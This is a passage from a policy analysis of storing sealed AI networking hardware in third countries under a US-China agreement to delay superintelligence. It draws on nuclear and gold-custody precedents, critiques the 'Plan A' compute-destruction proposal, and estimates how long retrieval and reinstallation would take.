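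Iran would receive natural uranium in exchange for the plates and repay its value in proportion to the plates returned. They would come back in batches containing no more than 5 kilograms of uranium oxide each. Iran could request the first batch as soon as the deal took effect. To get another, it had to turn the previous batch into finished fuel or targets (pieces of uranium that a reactor irradiates to make medical isotopes) and irradiate them, which makes the uranium harder to recover. The IAEA would check that Iran had done so and notify the commission and the states involved in the return.

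Each batch was far too small for a weapon. Five kilograms of oxide at that enrichment contain a little over 0.8 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs, and the IAEA counts about 25 kilograms of that isotope as enough for one bomb. Iran would have needed about 30 batches, and the checks were meant to stop it from accumulating more than one.

At least one batch came back in February 2017, when Iran received 5 kilograms of enriched uranium from Russia, along with the last of 149 tonnes of natural uranium, according to Tasnim News Agency's *Iran Receives Yellowcake, Enriched Uranium from Russia* (2017). An Iranian official said that the rest would stay in Russia and return case by case, as Iran needed it. Majidyar (2017), in *Uranium Shipments from Russia to Iran May Further Alarm Washington*, thought the delivery would add to worries about loopholes in the deal. Yet the United States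 belonged to the commission that had approved such returns just over a year earlier. A return that follows the agreed rules can still look like cheating to a suspicious rival, especially when the owner describes it as a private arrangement with a friendly host.

An AI agreement could release switches for permitted work in the same way. The custodian would hand over a few at a time, and inspectors would confirm where the owner had installed them before the owner got any more. The method would be weaker for switches than for fuel, because irradiation changes the fuel itself, while a technician can unplug a switch and carry it to another building. Inspectors would therefore have to keep checking every batch already released.

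### Offers to take the highly enriched uranium

Russia has repeatedly offered to take Iran's more highly enriched uranium too, and did so publicly in June 2025, shortly before the Israeli and American strikes. That September, President Masoud Pezeshkian said the United States had asked Iran to hand over all its enriched uranium in return for a three-month delay in restoring UN sanctions. He called this unacceptable, and the sanctions returned within days.

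Iran's position has hardly changed since. Its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said in June 2026 that the only acceptable solution was to dilute the uranium on Iranian soil (Xinhua's *Iran's FM says only acceptable way to handle enriched uranium is dilution* (2026)). On 11 November Russia's foreign ministry said that its offer to take the uranium out of Iran still stood and that the decision was entirely Tehran's, according to Sputnik's *俄外交部：俄罗斯提出将浓缩铀从伊朗运出的建议依然有效* (2026). The same day Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said Iran would not remove "a single atom" and had told Moscow so, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026). Rezaei wants to use the material in nuclear-powered ships and submarines, while the United States has made giving it up a key condition for ending the war (Vesti.az's *Иран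 заявил об отказе передавать обогащенный уран России*).

Ten days later Araghchi sounded a little more flexible. He was open to a deal on the stockpile if the uranium stayed in Iran and the terms reflected Iran's needs, according to El Plural's *Irán aceptaría un acuerdo con EEUU sobre su uranio enriquecido* (2026). But by then the talks had stalled over the stockpile, and mediators were warning of renewed fighting (webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026)). As of early December 2026, no transfer has been agreed.

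Iran refused to send its uranium to Russia, even though Russia had taken Iranian uranium before and returned some of it, which gave Iran better reason to trust Russia than almost any other country. Finding a host was evidently not the main difficulty. Perhaps Iran refused because the United States had left the 2015 deal and later bombed Iran, which made the stockpile one of the few things Iran had left to bargain with. The United States and China might be equally unwilling to ship their networking gear abroad during a crisis. An agreement that relies on a third country would probably need to move the hardware at the start, while both governments still want the agreement to work.

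### Libya's centrifuges and Ukraine's warheads

Libya gave up its equipment much faster. It announced on 19 December 2003 that it would abandon its nuclear, chemical and longer-range missile programmes, and on 27 January 2004 an American aircraft delivered about 25 tonnes of equipment and documents to Tennessee. The cargo included centrifuge parts, uranium hexafluoride and missile guidance systems. A ship carried more in March.

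Libya surrendered all this with no right of return, and the United States eased its sanctions later that year. The first delivery came less than six weeks after the announcement, whereas talks over the uranium bank in Kazakhstan took years. Libya could move quickly partly because nobody had to agree on rules for returning anything. It also had not yet built a working enrichment plant, so it gave up much less than a state would by shipping out the switches from its best cluster.

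In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi, who had made the 2003 agreement. North Korea's foreign ministry said at the time that the West had used the agreement to disarm Libya before attacking it. Whether or not that accusation is fair, it gives other governments a reason to hesitate before sending their best equipment to a rival.

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic warheads on its soil. Ukraine claimed ownership of them, but Moscow kept control of the launch codes. In January 1994 Ukraine agreed with Russia and the United States to send the warheads to Russia for dismantling, and Russia agreed to supply fuel for Ukraine's power reactors in return. In the first ten months, Ukraine was to send at least 200 warheads and Russia was to provide 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. The last warheads left Ukraine by June 1996.

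In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain also promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. All four countries agreed to consult if questions arose about these commitments. The promises were meant to last indefinitely, but Russia, which had received the warheads, broke them by annexing Crimea in 2014 and invading the rest of Ukraine in 2022. Ukraine could not have asked for the warheads back, because the agreement to transfer them had no return clause and was meant to end with their destruction.

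Ukraine could rely on the fuel more than on the assurances, because it could check each delivery while it still had warheads to withhold. A state that sends its switches abroad for money can likewise insist on payment at the border, but it has less protection if its reward is a rival's continued restraint. The owner therefore has good reason to want a right of return, and probably also a reason not to choose its rival as host.

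### Venezuela's gold in London

Gold is closer to sealed hardware in one respect, because the depositor keeps title and expects to get the property back. The Bank of England holds gold for many central banks, including 31 tonnes for Venezuela's. *Venezuela Asks Britain for $1.95bn of Gold Buried Under London* (Lopez, 2026) reports that Venezuela's gold has been frozen since 2019.

The dispute was over who could act for Venezuela's central bank, which owned the gold. Britain recognised the opposition leader Juan Guaidó as interim president in February 2019, while Nicolás Maduro still controlled the government in Caracas. Each man appointed a board for the bank, and each board claimed the right to give instructions about the gold. In December 2021 the UK Supreme Court held that British judges had to accept the British government's statement that Guaidó was head of state. The High Court then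 ruled for Guaidó's board in July 2022. Britain's decision to recognise Guaidó had settled which Venezuelans could control the gold, although Britain never claimed to own it.

The opposition dissolved Guaidó's interim government in early 2023, and American forces captured Maduro in January 2026. Delcy Rodríguez, now interim president, wrote to King Charles about the gold in July, after earthquakes had killed more than 3,800 people. In September Venezuela was reportedly close to a deal to move the gold to New York, where it could support government borrowing (The Jerusalem Post, *Venezuela seeks to transfer disputed UK gold reserves to New York*). But on 28 October Rodríguez was still demanding that the Bank return it, and she called the delay theft (Jamaica Observer, *Venezuelan leader demands Bank of England return gold*, 2026). She told her foreign ministry and attorney general to begin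 proceedings (De La Cruz, *Venezuela demands to the Bank of England the return of gold reserves*, 2026).

Despite a new government in Caracas, the gold was still in London at the end of November, and the Bank could not release any of it without a British court order, according to Cedar News' *Venezuela's 31 tonnes of gold are worth over $4 billion* (2026).

The gold has gained value during the delay. It is worth roughly $4 billion, about twice what it was worth in the 2022 court case (Martinez (2026), in *Venezuela Gold Doubles in Value in London*). Networking gear would lose value instead. If its value halved every two years, to take an illustrative rate, the owner would have about 9 per cent left after a seven-year dispute. A host could therefore do most of the damage of a seizure just by letting a lawsuit drag on.

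This exact quarrel is unlikely to recur, because nobody seriously disputes who governs the United States or China. But other quarrels could have the same effect, such as the host joining new sanctions against the owner. Chinese officials would probably think of 2022, when Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves after the invasion of Ukraine. An agreement could name the office whose instructions the host must accept, and add protection from sanctions to the kind of immunity that Kazakhstan gave the IAEA's uranium, though the host's parliament could still change the law.

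### Germany's gold in New York and Paris

Germany's experience was much smoother. Its central bank, the Bundesbank, had built up most of its gold abroad during the Cold War and left it there, partly to keep it out of Soviet reach. In January 2013 it announced that it would bring home 300 tonnes from New York and all 374 tonnes it held in Paris by 2020. It finished in August 2017, at a cost of about €7.7 million.

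Neither host objected to returning the gold. The German government had no dispute with either of them, nobody else claimed the gold, and holding another 674 tonnes in Frankfurt threatened no one. The hosts also had reputations to protect, since other central banks keep gold in New York and might have moved it if the Americans had refused Germany. A country that held AI hardware for only two owners would have less of a reputation to protect, though it might care about being seen as neutral in other matters.

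Even so, the gold came back slowly. In 2013 the Bundesbank moved only 37 tonnes, just 5 of them from New York, and critics in Germany publicly questioned whether the rest was there. The Bundesbank was in no hurry and checked the bars as they arrived, so the pace is weak evidence of how fast it could have acted in an emergency. Still, the experience suggests that the owner of a large store should practise a withdrawal before it needs one. A trial shipment of a few crates would test the paperwork and the host's goodwill at little cost.

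The Bundesbank also left more than 1,600 tonnes of gold in New York and London. It evidently still trusted both hosts, and storing gold with several hosts limited how much it could lose to any one.

### A host that keeps the property and a host that returns it too easily

A state that stores gold abroad worries mainly that the host will keep it. With sealed AI hardware, the owner's rival worries that the host will return it while the agreement still forbids its use. Germany did not have to explain why it wanted its gold back. If the United States or China could recover its switches on the same terms, storing them in a third country would add some delay and a visible shipment, but it would not really restrain either of them.

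A host friendly to the owner is more likely to release hardware improperly, while one closer to the owner's rival is more likely to find reasons for keeping it. Russia was an acceptable host for Iran's uranium in 2015 partly because Iran trusted it, but the same trust made outsiders nervous when 5 kilograms went back to Iran. A neutral country might avoid both risks if it could stay neutral under pressure from two much stronger states.

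Giving the host less discretion would help with both problems. The terms for Iran's fuel plates came closest, because they made each return depend on a fact that inspectors could check. Iran did not have to persuade Russia that its reasons were good, and Russia was not supposed to send a second batch as a favour. But the batches were small and the intended use was lawful. Nobody has tested such terms on property that could quickly give its owner a decisive advantage, or when the owner believed its rival had already cheated.

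## Should AI hardware be placed within a rival's reach?

Plan A, a proposal in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), would put new American data centres in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival country could seize or disable them. States that store property abroad usually look for a host that will protect it. The AI Futures Project, a small American research group known for its forecasts, offers Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, from 2030 to 2040.

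According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the plan's authors individually give it a 3 to 15 per cent chance of coming about. They also estimate a roughly 48 per cent chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. They propose placing AI hardware within a rival's reach to address this second risk.

### Gathering the chips in audited sites

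Under Plan A, the two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design or make them. They would then locate the existing chips and move almost all of them to licensed data centres that each side's auditors could inspect. Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario, calls these data centres "whitesites" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The planners think they could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips and have the monitoring technology ready in one or two years. Friedman is less hopeful because, by the project's own assessment, core work on inspections has not started or is behind schedule.

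Most of the tracing would be bookkeeping. Thomas Larsen, one of the authors, explained on Reserve's podcast *Buying Into the Singularity* that each company in the supply chain would declare what it had bought and sold. If the Dutch firm ASML says it sold a certain number of chipmaking machines to TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC's records should show the same number. Larsen thinks finding only 90 per cent of the chips would be worrying, because a leading AI company has about a tenth of the world's AI computing power, and the missing chips could supply a secret project of that size.

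Auditors could use the same method for networking gear, but it would probably be less accurate because more companies make optical transceivers than make advanced AI chips.

### The reasoning behind compute destruction

The first draft of Plan A had no provision for destroying anything. Larsen and his co-author Romeo Dean told Reserve that they added one after testing the plan in war games. In the games, the agreement kept breaking down after a few years, for example because a new president rejected it. By then the world had built much more computing power, so the race resumed at a far higher speed than if nobody had paused.

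The authors guess that ten times as much computing power would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. (In an intelligence explosion, AI systems take over AI research and quickly build better successors.) If that factor holds at every scale, then

speed-up = 5ⁿ for 10ⁿ times as much computing power.

A hundredfold increase in computing power gives a speed-up of 25, which turns 250 days into 10. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique by the researcher Tom Davidson, estimates that computing power in the scenario grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. After both increases, the speed-up would be about 600, and a year of progress would take less than a day. This is a guess about the effect of a ten-thousandfold increase and could easily be wrong, but even a speed-up of 25 leaves regulators very little time.

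Sealing networking gear would not remove this problem by itself. If companies kept buying newer accelerators to serve their users, the stored gear could connect more powerful chips each year, and unsealing it would release more training capacity than its owner had put away.

The authors call their solution mutually assured compute destruction. It is meant to work like this:

1. The United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China builds its new ones in Canada, next to the United States.
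2. If the agreement breaks down, each side moves to seize the other's data centres.
3. Each owner expects this and wrecks its own chips first. Larsen suggests acid or small explosives, with staff on site who could act before an attacker got control.
4. The two countries keep only the hardware they have at home, which the plan would hold at roughly the ratio that existed before the deal.
5. Because the build-up disappears with the agreement, neither side can profit by joining, expanding and then walking out.

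Plan A also has an electronic version. The chips would need codes from both countries every few hours, or after a set number of calculations, and would stop working if either country withheld its code. This would be far less violent, but Larsen does not want to rely on it because somebody might hack the mechanism. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in late July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the plan, recommends using both methods.

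The idea of threatening a rival's AI projects predates Plan A. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) described a standoff in which states sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thezvi treats compute destruction as a version of this standoff. Under Plan A, both sides would agree beforehand to make the sabotage easy.

Location matters because the plan is meant to avoid missile strikes. If American data centres stood in northern Virginia, China would have to bomb the outskirts of Washington to destroy them, which Kokotajlo thinks could easily start a world war. Canada would be little better for American hardware, since the United States could defend it there. In Mongolia, Chinese troops could reach the hardware overland, and the Americans would have strong reason to destroy the chips themselves.

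### Whether either side would carry out the threat

Nuclear deterrence works because an attacker fears retaliation. Davidson argues that under Plan A the same fear would protect a country that cheats. If the United States started a forbidden project, China could destroy the American data centres, but it would expect to lose its own in return. The economic damage would be certain and immediate, while people would still disagree about how dangerous the American project was. The plan also leaves chip factories and robots open to attack, so by the late 2030s carrying out the threat could mean destroying most of the physical economy.

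Destroying the data centres might also come too late. An American company that expected to lose them could copy out its trained model and research beforehand, and keep its lead in the race that followed.

Kokotajlo answered a similar objection in the 80,000 Hours interview. He wants deleting a rival's computing power to hurt the country that does it, so that countries save it for emergencies and don't do it over a tariff. He thinks a government would still do it if it believed that a rival was about to gain total dominance. He concedes that in a less clear case the others might lose their nerve and let the United States go ahead, but he considers even that better than today, because everyone would have had several years to study the risks.

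This is a fair defence of Plan A against having no plan, but it does not really answer Davidson's worry that governments will underrate the danger when they have to decide. One of Davidson's remedies is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres after a violation without asking a human, which few governments seem likely to accept. The other is to stop building new hardware and let capabilities grow slowly through better software. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative, though he prefers growth in hardware because nobody can uninvent an algorithm. A store of sealed networking gear fits better with Davidson's proposal to stop building hardware, since it takes training capacity out of use instead of adding more that somebody may later have to destroy.

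### Who would gain from destruction

Another critic, in the forum post *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, fears that one side might want the data centres destroyed. If China's economy depended less on AI than America's, China could join the arrangement, trigger the destruction and come out ahead. American officials would foresee this and refuse to sign. Chinese officials might also refuse, for fear that an unstable American president would trigger the destruction.

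Davidson's figures suggest that China would have a strong reason not to destroy the hardware. In the scenario, the United States has 35 per cent of the world's computing power in 2040 and China has 20 per cent. The home stockpiles, which would survive, are split 80 to 8 in America's favour. Destruction would therefore cut China's computing power from more than half of the American total to a tenth of it. The two arguments could both be right because they concern different things. A government preparing for a long AI race would care most about how much computing power remained, but one that wanted to cripple its rival's economy for a few months might accept being further behind in computing power afterwards.

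The forum post also criticizes Plan A for having no procedure for settling disputes short of destruction. In one of its examples, a practice is forbidden if most nations, weighted by bargaining power, consider it unsafe. One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal. The author added that openness about research and the threat of destruction would already be a significant improvement. The critic was not persuaded. A leader in Washington or Beijing would swap a diffuse risk from AI for the definite risk of an economy at a rival's mercy.

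### False alarms and pre-emptive attacks

Radar can detect a missile launch, and both nuclear powers know that it can. The forum post compares the warning sign for a dangerous AI project to a panel of experts, notorious for disagreeing, who announce that missiles may have been launched. Kokotajlo accepts much of this and says he worries most that regulators will approve something dangerous. He proposes publishing the research activity of training data centres as it happens, so that academics, foreign governments and rival companies can object. He says anyone who finds that insufficient should favour shutting development down altogether.

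Publication would help against an overconfident regulator, but it could make false alarms more common, since every competitor would have a reason to call its rival's work dangerous. Friedman expects the exposed sites to add to the pressure. These data centres would be valuable and deliberately easy to destroy, unlike nuclear forces, which states build to survive a first strike. A government that expected to lose its hardware within hours might attack first or try to seize the other side's chips intact.

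The sites would also need people ready to destroy the chips. Larsen imagines American soldiers inside the American data centres. Davidson fears that a cheating country could fly in troops to defend its own site and secretly disable the shutdown codes, and suggests banning the owner's military from anywhere near the host country. The two ideas conflict because soldiers sent to destroy the chips would look much like soldiers sent to defend the building. Civilian technicians under joint observation might satisfy both, though they would be easier to overpower.

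### How a store of crates would differ

Plan A is about working data centres, and several of the objections to it are weaker if the hardware is in storage. Stored switches earn nothing, so nobody loses income if they are destroyed. This makes the threat to destroy them more believable than Davidson thinks it would be for data centres, but it also removes the restraint that Kokotajlo relies on, because a government might destroy idle equipment over a much smaller dispute.

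The building also contains no trained model for the owner to copy. A broken seal is a clearer warning than a disputed experiment, but suspicions about a data centre elsewhere would still be ambiguous.

Shutdown codes would also work differently, because a switch without power can't respond to a missing code. Its makers could perhaps design it to require codes from both countries before restarting. The cables and simpler transceivers contain little or nothing to lock, and older switches might need new parts or software that both sides trusted.

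The larger difference is in what each side hopes to have left when the agreement ends. Plan A aims to have the new chips gone by then, so that the race resumes at its old speed. A state that puts its networking gear into storage presumably hopes to use it again. Keeping American switches in Mongolia would make it hard for the United States to resume training suddenly, but if relations with China collapsed, the United States would have to assume it would never get them back. Both sides might accept such a site for equipment they would otherwise have scrapped, with return possible only while they still agreed. The site would be a poor choice for equipment that either side regards as its insurance against being cheated.

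Even Plan A leaves each country some insurance of this kind. The home stockpiles, which Davidson calls "cold storage", stay beyond the rival's reach. They are the closest thing in the plan to a national store, and they are meant to reassure each side that it would be no worse off than before the deal.

### What a host can do to foreign-owned computing

Friedman objects that Plan A treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations, when they are sovereign states with their own interests. Luisa Rodriguez, the 80,000 Hours interviewer, thought Canadians might protest against hosting buildings that a foreign power was entitled to attack. Kokotajlo answered that the planners could choose other countries and that many would be eager. A host could ask for money, a view into the data centres or ownership of some of them. It would also gain the power to destroy the hardware, which he described as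 a huge concession to the host. He expects difficult negotiations over who gets that power and thinks they could plausibly cause the whole arrangement to fail.

Third-country custody addresses consent better than control. A host country that can wreck the hardware can also threaten to wreck it, and neither owner could be sure which side the host would take.

A host would have considerable power even without such a deal. Its courts, police and customs officers have the same power over a foreign-owned data centre as over a warehouse. A working data centre also depends on local electricity and network connections, which the host can cut without going near the building. Hardware stored in crates needs neither, so interference with it would be easier to see.

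The Netherlands showed how quickly a government can act against a foreign owner. Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars and electronics, belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech. On 30 September 2025, the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods to take the power to block or reverse company decisions, citing fears that Nexperia's technology and production would leave Europe. A week later, an Amsterdam court suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive and placed nearly all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an administrator, which left Wingtech as the owner but without control of the company.

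China responded by stopping exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, which packaged most of the company's chips. Carmakers on several continents ran short of parts or warned that they soon would, and on 19 November the minister suspended the order. The court's measures remained, and in February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation of the company. Court documents showed that American officials had told the Dutch months before the order that Nexperia would probably have to replace its chief executive to escape American trade restrictions. The minister denied acting under American pressure.

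A Chinese official considering a European host for sealed switches would notice that an old law written for emergencies had been enough and that the Americans had been involved. A European official would notice how expensive China's reply was. China could impose that expense because it controlled another part of the same supply chain. A small state that stored hardware for China and depended on Chinese trade would face similar pressure to return the hardware early.

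### Data embassies

Some governments have tried to limit the host's power by treaty. Under an agreement signed in 2017, Estonia keeps copies of essential state records in a government data centre in Luxembourg, an arrangement known as a data embassy. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the Estonian section without permission, and the servers and data are immune from search and seizure. The two countries needed a separate agreement because the rules on ordinary embassies were not written for data centres.

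Luxembourg has little to gain by breaking its promise, because Estonia keeps the originals at home and the two countries are allies in the European Union and NATO. Sealed hardware differs on both counts, since nobody can keep a second copy of a switch and the host country would be under pressure from at least one great power.

Saudi Arabia wants to offer something similar on a commercial scale. Its draft Global AI Hub Law, published for comment in April 2025, would let a foreign government run a data centre in Saudi Arabia under that government's own law. Other types of hub would serve companies and their customers. A host can repeal a domestic law more easily than it can leave a treaty, but the draft would also require agreements with the foreign governments concerned.

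A data embassy would not be enough for custody, because it protects the owner from the host but does not protect the sealed hardware from its owner. If American law governed a store of American switches abroad, the president could order it opened, and the host would have promised to keep its police out. A custody agreement would need to exempt the store from the host's courts without placing it under the owner's. The immunity should therefore belong to the custodian, as in Kazakhstan's agreement with the IAEA, or to both rivals jointly.

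### Attacks on data centres in the Gulf

Legal protection does not help against a state outside the agreement. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began new attacks on Iran, drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates during Iran's retaliation. Amazon also reported that a nearby drone strike had damaged a third site, in Bahrain. The strikes caused fires, structural damage and power failures, and firefighting caused water damage. Customers in the region lost online services.

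The attack offers some support for the reasoning behind Plan A, because Iran damaged American computing without hitting American soil. But the war had already begun, so we can learn little from it about whether such an attack would start one. The attack also exposes a gap in the plan, because while China and the United States watched each other, a third state could destroy one side's data centres and leave the other as the main suspect. The side that was attacked might then destroy its rival's data centres in retaliation for something the rival had not done.

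Sealed equipment is easier to protect from drones than a data centre, because a custodian could keep it in a tunnel or reinforced vault. People living nearby would still bear some of the risk, and a host would be entitled to ask for air defence as well as rent.

### A host both sides could accept

Canada and Mongolia are far from equal as hosts. Canada is an American ally and runs North American air defence jointly with the United States. In December 2018 it arrested Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, at the United States' request. China detained two Canadians days later, and none of the three went home until September 2021. Chinese leaders could easily imagine Canada freezing a Chinese warehouse on similar grounds.

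Mongolia sells most of its exports to China and borders only China and Russia, though it is not China's ally. After the Dalai Lama visited in November 2016, China imposed new charges on goods crossing the border, and the following month Mongolia's foreign minister said the Dalai Lama would not be invited again. Transit would be a worse problem for American switches in Mongolia than in Kazakhstan, because every route out crosses Russia or China.

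These are advantages under Plan A, which calls for hosts that the rival can easily enter. But if the hardware might one day be returned, both owners would need a host that neither could coerce alone. That host would need a coast or another secure route out, ties to both economies that it would not want to lose, and guards and air defences able to handle any threat short of a great power. Few countries meet all these conditions. Many of the wealthy states with reliable courts are American allies, and a neutral state may still depend on American technology or Chinese trade.

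Strict release terms, like those for Iran's fuel plates, would make the host's sympathies matter less, and both owners could monitor the warehouse continuously. If the host still opened the warehouse for one owner, the other could reclaim its own hardware only if the host couldn't block access to it. This is a reason not to keep both countries' hardware in the same warehouse.

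## How long would it take to bring stored hardware back into service?

An owner could probably reconnect a cluster of 100,000 accelerators in ten days to three months if its networking gear were stored next door and nobody objected. If an international body or another country held the gear, a dispute over its release could extend that to most of a year. Nobody has taken a network of this size out of storage, so these estimates are based on published counts and weights, a few documented construction times and many assumptions.

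Retrieval time has five parts:

retrieval time = authorisation (or forced entry) + loading and transport + customs and transit + reinstallation + testing

The total assumes that each stage starts when the previous one ends. A state that had planned ahead could overlap some stages, for instance by cleaning fibre connectors while the trucks were on the road, so even the low estimates below may be too high.

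### Counting and weighing the parts

Araujo, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6*, describe a network for a hypothetical cluster of 100,000 GPUs, each with a connection of 800 gigabits a second. They split each connection into eight slower ones, so that two layers of switches can do what usually takes three or four. OpenAI and Microsoft use the same approach in their largest training clusters. A switch in the lower layer has 256 of the slower connections leading down to GPUs and 256 leading up. A switch in the upper layer has 512, all leading down. The number of switches is therefore:

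- lower layer: 100,000 × 8 ÷ 256 = 3,125
- upper layer: 100,000 × 8 ÷ 512 ≈ 1,563

That makes 4,688 in all. Each GPU needs one link to the lower layer and the equivalent of one more between the layers. If every link uses fibre, each has a transceiver at both ends, which makes four transceivers per GPU, or 400,000 in total.

By the same paper's ratios, a three-layer network needs about 7,813 switches (two-thirds more) and about 600,000 transceivers (50% more), or six transceivers per GPU. The Next Platform's *Nvidia Weaves Silicon Photonics Into InfiniBand And Ethernet* (2025) supports the transceiver figure, giving the same ratio with 2.4 million transceivers for 400,000 GPUs.

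NVIDIA lists three switches with the right capacity, weighing 18.5, 23.5 and 26.9 kilograms. The lightest is made for racks with a shared power bar, so the low case below uses the 23.5-kilogram switch and the high case uses the 26.9-kilogram one. Cisco says an 800-gigabit transceiver weighs at most 100 grams.

| | Low case | High case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches | 4,688 | 7,813 | Calculated |
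| Transceivers | 400,000 | 600,000 | Calculated |
| Weight without packaging | 150 tonnes | 270 tonnes | Calculated |
| Extra weight of packaging | 50% | 100% | Assumed |
| Packed weight | 225 tonnes | 540 tonnes | Calculated |
| Trucks, at 20 tonnes each | 12 | 27 | Payload assumed |
| Freight aircraft, at 100 tonnes each | 3 | 6 | Payload assumed |
| Labour per switch | 1 hour | 2 hours | Assumed |
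| Labour per transceiver | 2 minutes | 5 minutes | Assumed |
| Technicians, each working 8 hours a day | 500 | 200 | Assumed |
| Reinstallation | 5 days | 41 days | Calculated |

The table also assumes that the fibre stays in the building. The accelerators would go on serving users during the agreement, and pulling out cables around running machines is risky. Mogul and Wilkes (2023) write in *Physical Deployability Matters* that their employer, Google, seldom removes old cables even when it adds new ones, because a technician might remove the wrong one or damage something nearby.

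### Installing and testing the network

The labour figures matter far more than the weights. Each extra minute per transceiver adds 10,000 hours of work in the high case, or about six days for 200 technicians. Mogul and Wilkes give a smaller example in which five extra minutes on each of 10,000 items adds about a week, which implies roughly five people working round the clock. Hiring more people helps only up to a point, since only a few can work on one rack at a time. However, a cluster of this size often fills several buildings, according to *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025), which would give a large crew more room.

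Technicians would then have to get the network working. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues, 2026) calls the network perhaps the hardest part of a new cluster to get running quickly, because it has hundreds of thousands of fragile optical cables and a little dust on a connector can cause a fault. The developers of the OLMo 2 language models had to test both of their new clusters before regular use, and found compute nodes listed in the wrong order and badly seated cables (*2 OLMo 2 Furious*, 2025). Technicians who had unplugged 400,000 transceivers and plugged them back in could expect many similar faults.

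The low case assumes that 2 per cent of the transceivers fail at first and that each takes half an hour to fix. That is 4,000 hours of work, or one day for 500 technicians. With two more days for trial runs, testing takes three days. The high case assumes that 5 per cent fail and that each takes an hour to fix. Repairs then take 200 technicians 19 days, and another 11 days of trial runs bring the total to 30.

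Newer networks don't need every link to work. Araujo and colleagues report that when OpenAI started a training job on 75,000 GPUs without first listing the bad links, the network routed around them and data losses fell to a very low level within a couple of minutes. OpenAI does make sure that every link between a GPU and the lower layer works before the job starts. Those links account for half of the 400,000 transceivers, so technicians could leave many faults among the other half until later.

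In older designs, one failed link could take a whole server out of the job. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, calculated that a new cluster of 100,000 GPUs with such a network would have its first failure after about 26 minutes, even if each link ran for five years on average before failing.

### How long real clusters took

Reinstallation and testing together would take 8 days in the low case and 71 in the high case. The best check on these estimates is Colossus, the 100,000-H100 cluster that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee. Musk said the whole project took 122 days, according to Fortune (2024). Training began 19 days after the first rack arrived, according to IT-Online.

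xAI's nineteen days falls well inside the range. xAI had to install the servers as well as the network, which suggests that a crew restoring only the network could be faster. But training may have begun before all 100,000 GPUs were connected, and xAI was working unusually fast, with NVIDIA's help. Khashab and colleagues contrast Colossus, which reached full capacity in four months, with conventional large data centres, which take one or two years.

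A more recent example took much longer. According to Lockwood's *GTC 2026 recap* (2026), Microsoft first ran racks of NVIDIA's GB200 chips in October 2024, but OpenAI did not release a model trained even partly on them until December 2025 at the earliest. Those 14 months include the training itself and the early problems of a new product. A network that had run for a year before storage should avoid most of those problems, so this example is better evidence about new hardware than about retrieval.

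### Lawful release and force under each arrangement

These estimates assume that the national store is next to the data centre, the international body's store is elsewhere in the owner's country, and the third country's store is a flight away, so that the effect of distance can be kept separate from that of permission. An international store abroad would have the same transport and customs times as the third country's. The figures are ranges in days, from low to high.

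| Stage | National custody | International custody | Third-country custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | 1–14 | 7–180 | 7–180 |
| Loading and transport | 1–3 | 2–5 | 4–14 |
| Customs and transit | 0 | 0 | 1–90 |
| Reinstallation | 5–41 | 5–41 | 5–41 |
| Testing | 3–30 | 3–30 | 3–30 |
| **Total with lawful release** | **10–88** | **17–256** | **20–355** |
| Forced entry, replacing authorisation | 0–1 | 1–7 | 1–30 |
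| **Total with force** | **9–75** | **11–83** | **13–115** |

The transport times and the low figures for authorisation are assumptions. The low figures assume that one official applies rules agreed in advance. Three of the high figures come from existing texts: the 14 days' notice in MIRI's draft treaty, the six months it can take to fill an empty seat on a tribunal for disputes over the uranium bank in Kazakhstan, and the 90 days' notice required by Kazakh customs rules. None of the ranges covers a custodian that refuses to release the hardware, as happened with Venezuela's gold.

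North Korea's single day at the fuel pool is the only real precedent for forced entry in the table. The other forced-entry figures are guesses. For third-country custody, the one-day figure assumes that the host chooses not to intervene. The thirty-day figure assumes that the owner takes the warehouse by military force, holds an airfield long enough for several heavy flights and finds the hardware undamaged. A host with a day's warning could wreck the switches, leaving the owner nothing to retrieve. The forced-entry totals also leave out customs clearance, which a state that had just seized a warehouse would probably skip.

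If release is lawful, distance seems to add only days, because the hardware is light. Moving the store from next door to another country adds 3 days of transport in the low case and 11 in the high case. In the high case, authorisation and customs take 270 of the third country's 355 days, reinstallation and testing take 71, and transport takes 14. In the low case, authorisation and customs together take 8 days, as do reinstallation and testing. These estimates assume air transport. An owner that could not fly the hardware out might wait weeks, as the uranium bank did for its first shipment.

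If a state takes the hardware back by force, the low totals are 9 days for national custody, 11 for international custody and 13 for third-country custody. Foreign guards and a border cause a long delay only if the guards refuse to hand over the hardware or the host country refuses to let it leave. If the guards step aside and the host lets the aircraft leave, third-country custody gives the rival four more days than a locked room beside the data centre would.

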